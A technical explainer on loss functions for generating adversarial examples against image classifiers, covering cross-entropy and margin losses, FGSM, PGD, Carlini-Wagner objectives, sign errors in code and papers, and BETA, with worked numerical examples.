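# Loss functions for generating adversarial examples, and how attacks decide when to stop

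## What an attack on a classifier has to solve

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack changes the image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the classifier returns the wrong label. The changed image is called an adversarial example, a term that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found an adversarial example close to every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

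An attack searches for an input that changes the classifier's label, but the label gives almost no guidance because it stays the same until it flips. Attackers therefore try to increase a smoother quantity, the loss, which they hope rises as the label gets closer to changing. They also need a rule for when to stop.

### Logits, probabilities and the predicted class

The last layer of a typical neural classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores, z₁ to z_K for K classes, are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum:

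pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for truck. The exponentials are 54.6, 12.2 and 2.7, which add up to 69.5, so the probabilities are 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is also the one with the highest logit because exponentiation preserves their order.

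The true class leads its nearest rival here by 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. This lead is the logit margin, m. The margin is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. The crossing is the point in an attack where the margin turns negative.

### What counts as a small change

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. Given an image x that the classifier labels correctly, an adversarial example is another image within a distance ε of x that the classifier assigns to a different class. Its pixel values must all lie between 0 and 1.

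Most attacks measure the size of a change to an image with one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Neither matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), but both are easy to compute and enforce.

The most common limit for small images is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets an attack change each value by up to eight levels, for example from 120 to anywhere between 112 and 128. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 such values, and the attack may change all of them at once. Changing every value by eight levels gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, well over the 0.5 that benchmarks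 commonly allow under the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5, however, lets an attack change a single value by 127 levels if it changes nothing else.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation, based on a linear model, of why a change of eight levels can matter. If the model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size w and adds up the results, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε·w·n. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 0.96. Random noise makes a poor attack because moves of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and would typically shift the total by about 0.02. Szegedy's team saw the same contrast on handwritten digits. The classifier still got about half of the images right when heavy random noise left them hardly readable, but it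 got none right when the changes were adversarial and far fainter.

### Why the error itself is no guide

The attacker wants to raise the error, which is 0 when the prediction is right and 1 when it is wrong. Backpropagation efficiently computes the gradient of any smooth network output, which lists how that output responds to each input value. But the gradient of the error is useless, because the error is flat everywhere except where the prediction switches between right and wrong, and there it jumps. For example, if a small change to the cat photograph lowers the cat logit from 4.0 to 3.9, the error stays at 0.

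So the attacker picks a substitute loss that does change when the pixels change slightly. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability. In the cat example, the same nudge raises it from 0.241 to 0.264, and its gradient shows which pixel changes would raise it further. Another common choice is minus the logit margin. However, a rising loss doesn't guarantee that the label will ever change.

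All this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model completely and can compute its gradients. The US standards agency NIST (2025) acknowledges that this assumption is very strong, but says the main reasons for making it are to test a system against the worst case and to evaluate proposed defences.

### Which wrong class, and how large a change

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims at one chosen class. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the standard approach, which is to raise the loss for the true label in an untargeted attack and lower the loss for the target label in a targeted one. The choice of loss affects the search more than it affects what counts as success. An evaluator who would accept any mistake can still aim at dog, then at truck, and keep whichever attempt works. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted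 attack as a version of trying every target in turn that takes less computation but is often less accurate.

Attackers also pose the size of the change in two different ways. A fixed-budget attack sets ε in advance and looks for a crossing inside it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change, y the true label and L the substitute loss. A minimum-norm attack leaves the size open and looks for the smallest change that works:

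minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the predicted class of x + δ differing from y

The size of that smallest change is the image's distance to the boundary. A fixed-budget attack gives a yes or no for each image, while a minimum-norm attack gives a distance that answers the question for any budget. If a minimum-norm attack on five images finds crossings at distances of 1, 3, 6, 9 and 14 levels, then three of the images survive a budget of 4/255, two survive 8/255 and one survives 12/255.

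Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that evaluators should report this whole curve, because the curves of two models can cross. When they varied ε, all ten ImageNet models in their ℓ∞ ranking moved by at least two places. This is a fair criticism of leaderboards, but testing at a fixed budget is still the norm, and it is more direct for someone with one threat and one limit in mind.

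### One step, then many

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow and his co-authors called it the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The formula uses only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full ε. For a targeted attack, the plus becomes a minus and the target label t replaces y, which is the form Carlini and Wagner give. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted version as one step of gradient descent on the loss for the target label.

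Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats a smaller step of size α and returns to the allowed set after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

next x = Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

The projection Π moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each pixel value to its permitted range. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attack usually steps along the gradient, scaled to a set length, instead of along its signs. The method is called projected gradient descent, although it increases the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

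This can be done by hand for a grey image with two pixels. Their stored values are 120 and 4, so x₁ = 120/255 and x₂ = 4/255. The classifier has two classes. The true class has the logit 2.98 − 6x₁ + 4x₂ and the other always has the logit 0, so the margin equals the true class's logit, which is 0.219 for this image. The example uses ε = 8/255 and α = 5/255.

Softmax gives the true class a probability of 0.555. The gradient of the cross-entropy is (1 − 0.555) times (6, −4), or about (2.67, −1.78). Its first component is positive and its second is negative, so the step raises the first pixel five levels to 125 and lowers the second five levels to −1. Pixel values can't be negative, so the projection returns the second pixel to 0. A second step in the same directions would take the first pixel to 130, but its limit is 128, so it would stop there.

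| | Pixel values | Logit margin | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120, 4 | 0.219 | 0.590 | right |
| After step 1 | 125, 0 | 0.039 | 0.674 | right |
| After step 2 | 128, 0 | −0.032 | 0.709 | wrong |

With its result clipped to valid pixel values, FGSM reaches 128 and 0 in one step because this toy classifier is a logistic regression. Goodfellow et al. pointed out that for logistic regression, the one-step method finds the most damaging change possible. On their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, so recomputing it along the way usually helps.

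An attack on an undefended network seldom needs many steps. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked a standard ImageNet model with ε = 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, and the median number of steps needed to cause a misclassification was three.

### A crossing is proof, a failure is not

Evaluators summarise an attack's results as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the attack. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack finds adversarial examples for 400 of those, 500 remain, so the robust accuracy is 50%.

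Anyone can verify the 400 successes by feeding the changed images to the classifier, as long as the attacker has first rounded them to whole pixel levels and checked that they are still misclassified. The attack establishes very little about the 500 survivors. There may be no adversarial example within the limit, or the search may have missed one. Checking every possibility is infeasible because a single CIFAR-10 image, with 17 permitted levels for each of its 3,072 values, has roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted variants. A better attack that broke 60 of the survivors would lower measured robust accuracy to 44%, and no attack could raise it again. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true share, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli stress in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). A minimum-norm attack has the same limitation, since the distance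 it finds is never less than the true distance to the boundary. Lower bounds require a mathematical proof about the network, which is much harder to get.

### How the field got here, and who runs attacks now

Researchers were fooling linear spam filters by 2004, according to NIST. Szegedy's team fooled deep networks in 2013 with a slow minimum-norm search, and a year later FGSM made attacks fast. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner compared seven substitute losses and used the best one to break defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image. Mądry's team then trained a network on the worst images that PGD could find, and it reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported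 for nearly all of the more than 50 published models it was tested on.

The problem is still open. Salvatore's team cites an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unchanged images and 0% robust accuracy under a perturbation limit of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 defended models under the same limit, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44% and a maximum of 75.28%.

People who build defences probably run these attacks most often. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) is typical. It uses ten-step PGD after every pass through the training data to pick which version of the network to keep, and AutoAttack for the final score. The maintainers of RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which Bunzel took the models, run standard attacks to separate real progress from overestimates. Companies in Europe will also have a legal reason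 to run attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, on the EU's AI Act, lists adversarial examples among the threats that high-risk systems must address where appropriate. An annotated copy of *Article 15* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for this duty for systems listed in the Act's Annex III.

An attacker has to make several choices in order, because a later choice rarely makes up for an earlier mistake. The first choices are the norm, the limit on the perturbation and the kind of error that counts as success. Next come the loss and its sign; if the sign is reversed, every step makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. The attacker then has to check that the loss has a usable gradient on this model, and decide whether a single loss or a single target class is enough. After that, the attacker chooses the step size, the number of steps and the starting points,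 and then the rule for stopping on each image. The attack will probably fail on some images, and the evaluator must then decide whether the model is robust on those images or the attack was too weak.

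## Writing the loss and getting its sign right

An attack's core takes only a few lines of code, but a sign error can occur in at least three places: the loss formula, the image update, and the switch between untargeted and targeted mode. One wrong sign reverses the attack without producing an error message, while a second cancels the first. Writing the losses out in full, with numbers, before running anything can catch these errors.

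### Cross-entropy and margin in both modes

Substituting the softmax formula into the definition of cross-entropy, CE, gives an expression in the logits alone:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

For the cat photograph with logits 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, the loss is −4.0 + 4.241 = 0.241. The usual argument for raising it, which *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks* (2024) repeats, is that training lowered this loss, so raising it should make the model worse.

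As a formula, the logit margin is

m = z_y − max zᵢ over all i ≠ y

The margin loss is −m, so it rises above 0 when the input crosses the decision boundary. From here on, the attacker maximises the loss. A loss from a paper or library that minimises must be negated to fit this convention.

Targeted losses use the same formulas, with the target class t in place of the true class y, but the attacker now minimizes them. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) gives both CE and the margin loss in this form, with the margin loss cut off at 0. It uses the margin loss for handwritten digits and CE for ImageNet.

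Suppose an attack changes the cat photograph's logits from (4.0, 2.5, 1.0) to (3.0, 3.2, 2.0). The probabilities are now 0.386 for cat, 0.472 for dog and 0.142 for truck, so the classifier labels the image "dog". Dog is the target class in the targeted rows of this table.

| Loss | Formula | Direction | Value that marks success | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE, untargeted | −log p_y | maximise | none | 0.241 | 0.951 |
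| CE, targeted | −log p_t | minimise | none | 1.741 | 0.751 |
| Margin loss, untargeted | max zᵢ (i ≠ y) − z_y | maximise | above 0 | −1.5 | 0.2 |
| Margin loss, targeted | max zᵢ (i ≠ t) − z_t | minimise | below 0 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

If the attacker had targeted the truck class, the targeted margin loss would have fallen from 3.0 to 1.2. That is still above 0, so the image would fail as a targeted attack even though it succeeds as an untargeted one.

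With more than two classes, no single CE value marks the point where an attack succeeds, because CE depends only on the true class's probability and not on how the other classes share the rest. If the true class is cat and its probability is 0.4, CE is 0.916. The classifier is right if dog and truck have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, but wrong if they have 0.5 and 0.1. With two classes, CE has an exact threshold of log 2, or 0.693, which the attack on the two-pixel image passed on the second step.

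The derivatives with respect to the logits give a quick way to check the sign on paper. An untargeted loss has the wrong sign if the derivative for the true class is positive. For CE, the derivatives are pᵢ for each wrong class and p_y − 1 for the true class, so on the original cat photograph they are −0.214 for cat, 0.175 for dog and 0.039 for truck. For the margin loss, they are −1, 1 and 0.

Some losses change their effective sign partway through an attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks* lists three alternatives to CE. One is minus the largest logit, and another is the second-largest logit. Both are meant for images that the model classifies correctly at the start, when the largest logit belongs to the true class and raising either loss works against that class. After the crossing in the example, though, the largest logit is dog's 3.2 and the second-largest is cat's 3.0.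 An attack that ranks the logits again at every step would then lower dog's logit or raise cat's, depending on the loss, and might undo its own success. The attacker can avoid this by stopping at the crossing or by using the original image to fix which classes the formula refers to.

### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier predict a chosen class t. That condition is awkward for an optimiser to handle directly, so they used a function f that is at most 0 exactly when the classifier predicts t. The attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant times f. They proposed seven candidates for f, all for targeted attacks.

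In the formulas below, F stands for probabilities and Z for logits, and each maximum runs over every class except t. A superscript plus replaces negative values with 0, and softplus(e) is log(1 + exp(e)), a smooth version of the same operation. The numbers are for the cat photograph with dog as the target.

| | Formula as printed | Before | After | At most 0 exactly on success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
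| f₁ | −CE for class t + 1 | −0.741 | 0.249 | no, reversed |
| f₂ | (max Fᵢ − F_t)⁺ | 0.610 | 0 | yes |
| f₃ | softplus(max Fᵢ − F_t) − log 2 | 0.351 | −0.042 | yes |
| f₄ | (0.5 − F_t)⁺ | 0.325 | 0.028 | no, too strict |
| f₅ | −log(2F_t − 2) | undefined | undefined | no |
| f₆ | (max Zᵢ − Z_t)⁺ | 1.5 | 0 | yes |
| f₇ | softplus(max Zᵢ − Z_t) − log 2 | 1.008 | −0.095 | yes |

Three of the seven fail the condition. The simplest case is f₅, where 2F_t − 2 has no logarithm because a probability is never more than 1, so the expression is never positive. The intended formula may have been −log(2F_t), without the "− 2". That version and f₄ still miss some successes, because both stay positive until the target's probability reaches one half. In the example, dog is already the most likely class at 0.472, but f₄ is still 0.028.

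f₁ has the wrong sign for a targeted attack, because minimising it raises the target's CE and so drives the classifier away from the target. In the example, it is negative before the attack starts and positive after the attack has succeeded. The most likely explanation is that f₁ is left over from a list of untargeted objectives and the notation later changed. The note under the formulas defines a letter s for the correct class, but none of the seven formulas uses it. With s in place of t, f₁ becomes an untargeted objective, and minimising it correctly lowers the true class's probability. An early version of the paper also says that the best objective had to be modified for targeted attacks. Reversing the sign of f₁ doesn't fully fix the targeted version, because CE − 1 is at most 0 whenever the target's probability is at least 0.368, and another class can still have a probability of 0.6.

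Carlini knows about the errors. He built a test for language models from this passage, called *find bug in paper*, in which the model must identify which of the seven formulas break the stated condition. The answer key lists 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. It looks wrong about f₃ and f₇, which meet the condition because softplus(e) is at most log 2 exactly when e is at most 0. Ties can't explain the discrepancy, because f₂ and f₆ also count a tie as a success and the key doesn't list them.

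f₆ performed best and became the CW loss. It is the targeted margin loss with negative values set to 0.

### The confidence parameter κ

In the attack itself, Carlini and Wagner move the cut-off from 0 to −κ:

f = max( max Zᵢ (i ≠ t) − Z_t , −κ )

The parameter κ (kappa) is how far, in logits, the attacker wants the target class to lead its strongest rival. Until the lead reaches κ, minimising f pushes the target's logit up and the rival's down. While the lead is above κ, f stays at −κ, so its gradient is zero. With κ = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives f = −0.2 and the attack keeps widening the lead, but a lead of 1.6 gives f = −1 and minimising f no longer widens it.

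A minimum-norm attack then continues to minimise the size of the change, which pulls the image back towards the original until the lead drops to about κ. A fixed-budget attack with plain gradient steps has no other term to minimise, so the image stays where it is.

Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main attacks, which puts the final image almost on the boundary. This is the right choice for measuring the smallest change, but their formula treats pixel values as continuous, and rounding them to whole levels can move the image back across the boundary. When that happened, they searched nearby images by changing one pixel value at a time. A higher κ makes the result more likely to survive rounding but requires a larger change. They also suggest testing a defence by generating high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and checking whether they fool the defended one too.

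For an untargeted attack that maximises, the equivalent loss is min(−m, κ). Copying the "max with 0" from f₆ to get max(−m, 0) puts the cut-off at the wrong end. The sign of m is right, but the loss is exactly 0 on every correctly classified image, so the gradient is zero from the start and the attack never moves.

### How libraries sign the margin loss

Carlini and Wagner's published code, *l2 attack*, minimises, and it has one line for each mode:

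- targeted: max(0, other − real + CONFIDENCE)
- untargeted: max(0, real − other + CONFIDENCE)

Both lines are correct, but the variable names are easy to misread. The variable "real" holds the logit of the label the user supplied, which in targeted mode is the target, not the real class. A comment beside the targeted line describes the aim as making "the other class most likely", but minimising that loss lowers the variable "other".

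The code also adds κ inside the maximum, whereas the paper's formula uses −κ as the cut-off. This raises every loss value by κ without changing the gradient, so the value that marks success also rises by κ. At a lead of 0.2 with κ = 1, the paper's f is −0.2 and the code's loss is 0.8. The code's loss doesn't reach 0 until the lead is 1, so a user who waits for 0 will stop long after the prediction has changed.

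The same pair of lines appears in the *carlini wagner* module of AdverTorch, an attack library for PyTorch. Huawei's MindArmour uses the same targeted form, according to MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* (2019). Anyone moving one of these lines into a PGD loop that uses gradient ascent has to negate it.

A smaller trap is in how the code computes "other", the largest logit among the remaining classes. It multiplies the supplied class's logit by 0, then subtracts 10,000 from that entry to keep it from being the maximum. Without the subtraction, the entry would be 0, which is larger than the other logits when they are all negative. For example, if the logits are −1, −3 and −4 and the supplied class is the first, "other" would be 0 instead of −3. The code would then compute a margin of −1 instead of 2 and count a correct prediction as a crossing.

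Libraries also differ in how the user chooses the mode. In an older version of CleverHans, a label passed as "y" makes the attack untargeted, and a label passed as "y_target" makes it targeted. Carlini and Wagner's code has a separate switch. If a user leaves the switch on targeted and supplies true labels, the loss for the cat photograph with κ = 0 is max(0, 2.5 − 4.0) = 0, so the smallest change that meets the attack's goal is no change. A success check that compares the prediction with the supplied label will still pass. The signs of this mistake are a success rate close to the clean accuracy and distances of 0.

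### A sign error in print

Formulas in papers can be wrong even when the experiments were right. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) studies attackers who can see a classifier's outputs but not its gradients. Its untargeted loss is the margin loss, the largest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. The paper states that an image is adversarial whenever this loss is below 0, but the inequality should point the other way. For the cat photograph, the loss is −1.5 at the start, when the classifier is right, and 0.2 after the crossing, when it is wrong.

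Roith and colleagues also leave the direction of the search unclear. They compare natural evolution strategies, which maximise their objective, with consensus-based optimisation, which minimises it. Consensus-based optimisation keeps a group of candidate images and draws them towards a weighted average in which the candidates with the lowest objective count most. The paper gives a single objective, equal to the loss with no minus sign. That suits the evolution strategies, but consensus-based optimisation would minimise the loss and so search for the images that the classifier gets right most confidently.

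In the introduction, they say that a targeted attack maximises minus the loss for the target label. The loss they later give for targeted attacks, log p_t, already includes that minus sign. Anyone rebuilding the attack who applied the introduction's rule to log p_t would negate twice and drive the target's probability down.

These are almost certainly presentation errors, because the consensus-based attack couldn't have succeeded so often while searching in the wrong direction. It had no failures in the targeted test on CIFAR-10, and it failed on at most 1.5% of images in untargeted attacks on three ImageNet networks.

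### What a wrong sign looks like in a run

The two runs below illustrate the symptoms on the two-pixel image from the first PGD example. The only difference between them is the sign in the update.

| | Pixels, correct sign | Margin | True-class probability | Pixels, wrong sign | Margin | True-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120, 4 | 0.219 | 0.555 | 120, 4 | 0.219 | 0.555 |
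| Step 1 | 125, 0 | 0.039 | 0.510 | 115, 9 | 0.415 | 0.602 |
| Step 2 | 128, 0 | −0.032 | 0.492 | 112, 12 | 0.533 | 0.630 |

If the loss has the wrong sign, each attack step makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. Robust accuracy on the test set is then about the same as clean accuracy. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right, those 900 stay right and the evaluator measures 90% robust accuracy. A script that checks only the predictions after the attack can give a higher figure, because the attack also moves some of the 100 misclassified images into their true class. If it corrects 60 of them, the script prints 96%.

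Robust accuracy can equal clean accuracy because the loss has the wrong sign, because its gradient is zero, or because the program evaluates the original images by mistake. The true class's probability distinguishes a sign error from the other two, since it rises when the sign is wrong and stays the same when the image doesn't change.

A single step is enough to catch a sign error. The test uses a hundred or so images that the classifier gets right, with any random starting point switched off. It computes each image's margin directly from the logits and the true labels, before and after one small step, such as 1/255. The margin should fall on nearly all the images, and it should rise after a step of the same size in the opposite direction. On the two-pixel image, the margin goes from 0.219 to 0.180 in the attack's direction and to 0.258 in the other. An occasional exception in a deep network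 is not a concern, because the loss can curve within a single step, and a smaller step should resolve it.

It is important to watch the margin rather than the loss. Suppose the attacker has coded m where −m belongs. In the run with the wrong sign, the loss climbs steadily from 0.219 to 0.533, as it would in a working attack. A margin computed separately from the attack's code reveals the mistake because it rises when it should fall.

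The size of the change can also reveal an error in the gradient. For a small step along the signs of the gradient, the loss should rise by about the step size times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The CE gradient on the two-pixel image is (2.67, −1.78), so a step of 1/255 should add 4.45/255, or 0.0175. The actual rise is 0.0177. If the loss moves in the right direction but by a small fraction of the predicted amount, the sign is correct but the gradient needs checking.

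The progress of a targeted attack is measured by the target's logit minus the largest other logit, which should increase. The true class's margin is a poor substitute. If the true class is cat and the target is truck, the attack may lower cat's logit and raise dog's, so cat's margin can fall while truck gets no closer to being the predicted class.

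## Why the highest cross-entropy need not be a misclassification

An attack that maximises cross-entropy searches for the image where the true class's probability is lowest, but the attacker needs an image where some other class scores higher than the true one. The image with the highest cross-entropy may still be classified correctly, so even a perfect maximiser can miss an adversarial example within the perturbation limit. The margin loss avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. This advantage comes from the attack's objective, so it would remain even if every gradient were perfect.

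### How tightly cross-entropy fixes the margin

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_y) puts CE in a more useful form:

CE = log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), summed over all i ≠ y

The sum has K − 1 terms. The largest belongs to the true class's strongest rival and equals e^(−m). The other terms are positive and no larger than that one, so the sum lies between e^(−m) and (K − 1)·e^(−m). Therefore

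log(1 + e^(−m)) ≤ CE ≤ log(1 + (K − 1)·e^(−m))

With three classes and a margin of 1.5, the cat photograph must have a CE between 0.201 and 0.369, and its actual CE is 0.241. CE is close to the lower bound when one other class has nearly all the remaining probability, and it reaches the upper bound when the other classes are equally likely.

At the crossing, m is 0 and the bounds become log 2 and log K. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that these are the exact thresholds: a CE below log 2 guarantees a correct prediction, and a CE above log K guarantees an error. Between the two, the prediction can be either correct or wrong.

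| Number of classes | Certainly right if CE is below | Certainly wrong if CE is above | True-class probability at the upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 1.099 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 6.908 | 0.001 |

Solving the bounds for the margin m shows that two images with the same cross-entropy can have margins that differ by almost log(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

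*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that comes close to both thresholds. With a thousand classes, the example could consist of two images. On the first, the true class has a probability of 0.0011, one rival has 0.0009 and the other 998 have 0.001 each, so the classifier is right with a cross-entropy of 6.81. On the second, the true class has 0.4999 and a single rival has 0.5001, so the classifier is wrong with a cross-entropy of only 0.693. An attacker who chose the image with the higher cross-entropy would take the first, which is correctly classified.

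### With two classes, the losses agree

When K is 2, the upper and lower bounds are equal, and CE is log(1 + e^(−m)). CE therefore always falls as m rises, so CE and the margin loss rank all inputs in the same order and reach their maximum at the same inputs.

The gradients of CE and the margin loss point the same way, because the gradient of CE is the gradient of the margin loss multiplied by 1 − p_y, which is positive. PGD under an ℓ∞ limit therefore takes the same path with either loss, provided that 1 − p_y doesn't round to zero.

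Cross-entropy (CE) and the margin can disagree when there is a third class. Suppose an attack raises the truck logit of the cat photograph from 1.0 to 2.4 and leaves cat at 4.0 and dog at 2.5. CE rises from 0.241 to 0.354, which looks like progress, but the margin is still 1.5 because dog still has the highest logit after cat.

### A counterexample with three classes

Robey and colleagues constructed a small linear classifier on which the CE maximum is correctly classified although an adversarial example exists. The input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the logits are

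z₁ = −x₂, z₂ = −x₁, z₃ = x₁

The starting input is (0, −1), its true class is class 1, and the attacker may move it by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.8. The logits at the start are (1, 0, 0).

Increasing x₂ lowers the true class's logit. Increasing x₁ raises class 3's logit and lowers class 2's by the same amount. At the start, classes 2 and 3 have the same probability, so their contributions to the x₁ component of the cross-entropy gradient cancel. The gradient is (0, 0.424), and the attack increases only x₂ until it uses up its budget at (0, −0.2).

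This is the highest CE anywhere within the budget. Robey and colleagues read the maximum off a plot, but a short calculation confirms it. If the attack changes the input by (a, b), then

CE = log(1 + 2·cosh(a)·e^(b − 1))

where cosh(a) is the average of e^a and e^(−a). Maximising CE therefore means maximising log cosh(a) + b. Because log cosh(a) is never more than a²/2, and a² is at most 0.64 − b², this quantity is at most 0.32 + b − b²/2. That bound is highest at the largest allowed b, which is 0.8, and there a has to be 0.

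An attacker who instead targets class 3 maximises z₃ − z₁, which equals a + b − 1. The best direction is diagonal, with a and b both equal to 0.8/√2, or about 0.566.

| | Input | Logits | True-class probability | CE | Logit margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.576 | 0.551 | 1 | right |
| Highest CE | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.379 | 0.970 | 0.2 | right |
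| Highest margin loss | (0.566, −0.434) | 0.434, −0.566, 0.566 | 0.399 | 0.920 | −0.131 | wrong |

The diagonal move leaves the true class with slightly more probability, but it takes probability from class 2 and gives class 3 enough to become the predicted class. Both CE values fall between log 2 and log 3, a range in which the input may or may not be misclassified.

More steps wouldn't help the CE attack, because it has already reached the maximum. New starting points wouldn't change where it ends up, because CE has no other local maximum in the allowed disc. The attack could still succeed by luck if it checked the label along the way, since a random start might land in one of two small regions where the classifier is wrong. Together, these regions cover about 5% of the disc.

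### BETA, and why attacker and defender need different losses

Robey and colleagues turned this into an attack called BETA, short for Best Targeted Attack. It works on one difference between two logits at a time:

1. For each wrong class j, BETA keeps a separate changed copy of the image.
2. At every step, it moves each copy to increase z_j − z_y, then projects it back into the allowed set. A standard optimiser such as Adam or RMSprop chooses the size and direction of the move.
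3. After the last step, it returns the copy with the largest difference.

In the three-class example, BETA finds two equally good points, one for class 2 and one for class 3, and both are adversarial.

The reasoning behind BETA starts from how defenders use CE. In the form of adversarial training that Mądry's team made standard, the attacker changes the images to raise CE, and the defender adjusts the network to lower it. Lowering CE makes sense for the defender because CE is at least log 2 on every misclassified image, so the error rate can't exceed the average CE divided by log 2. For instance, if the average CE on the attacked images is 0.069, the classifier gets at most 10% of them wrong.

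Raising CE does not guarantee a misclassification. In a ten-class problem, an attack could raise CE to 2.0 on every image without changing any predicted label. Robey and colleagues therefore argue that the attacker should maximise the margin loss while the defender keeps minimising CE. They prove that if the largest value of z_j − z_y, over all wrong classes j and all allowed changes, is positive, the change that attains it produces an adversarial example. If that value is negative, no allowed change produces one.

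The argument about the attacker is correct, but the measured gains are small. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against ten-step PGD, ten steps of BETA reduced robust accuracy to 43.64%, compared with 45.91% for 40 steps of ordinary PGD. BETA used more computation, since ten steps for each of nine wrong classes need 90 gradients. On nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 models of 2023, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's. A targeted attack taken from AutoAttack, also run for 30 steps, did at least as well as BETA on all nine, so the choice of optimiser probably matters little here.

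The benefit for training is less clear. Training on BETA's examples prevented robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as training continues. But at their best points in training, networks trained with ten-step BETA and ten-step PGD had almost the same robust accuracy under a stronger attack, 44.32% and 44.36%.

The margin loss reliably indicates misclassification only for one image at a time. Suppose one model has a worst-case margin loss of −0.1 on each of 100 images, so it classifies all of them correctly under attack. Another has a loss of 0.01 on 99 images and −20 on the last. The second model has the lower average loss, −0.19, but it gets 99 images wrong. Le and colleagues prove that a model with a lower average loss can make more errors at any perturbation budget, whether the loss is cross-entropy, the margin loss or one of several related losses.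 An evaluator should therefore count the images whose margin loss crosses zero instead of averaging the loss.

### How often this happens in trained networks

The same thing happens in real networks as in the artificial linear example. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) call such inputs "high-loss non-adversarial examples" and print all ten logits for one pair of images, both made from the same original under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

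| | True-class logit | Strongest rival's logit | Logit margin | True-class probability | Rival's probability | Other eight classes | CE | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 1.438 | 1.036 | 0.402 | 30.25% | 20.24% | 49.51% | 1.196 | failed |
| Second image | 2.864 | 3.367 | −0.503 | 34.74% | 57.45% | 7.81% | 1.057 | succeeded |

The attack pushed the true class's probability lower on the first image than on the second, but on the first image, eight classes that were never close to being the top prediction held half of the total probability. On the second image, nearly all the probability that the true class lost went to one other class.

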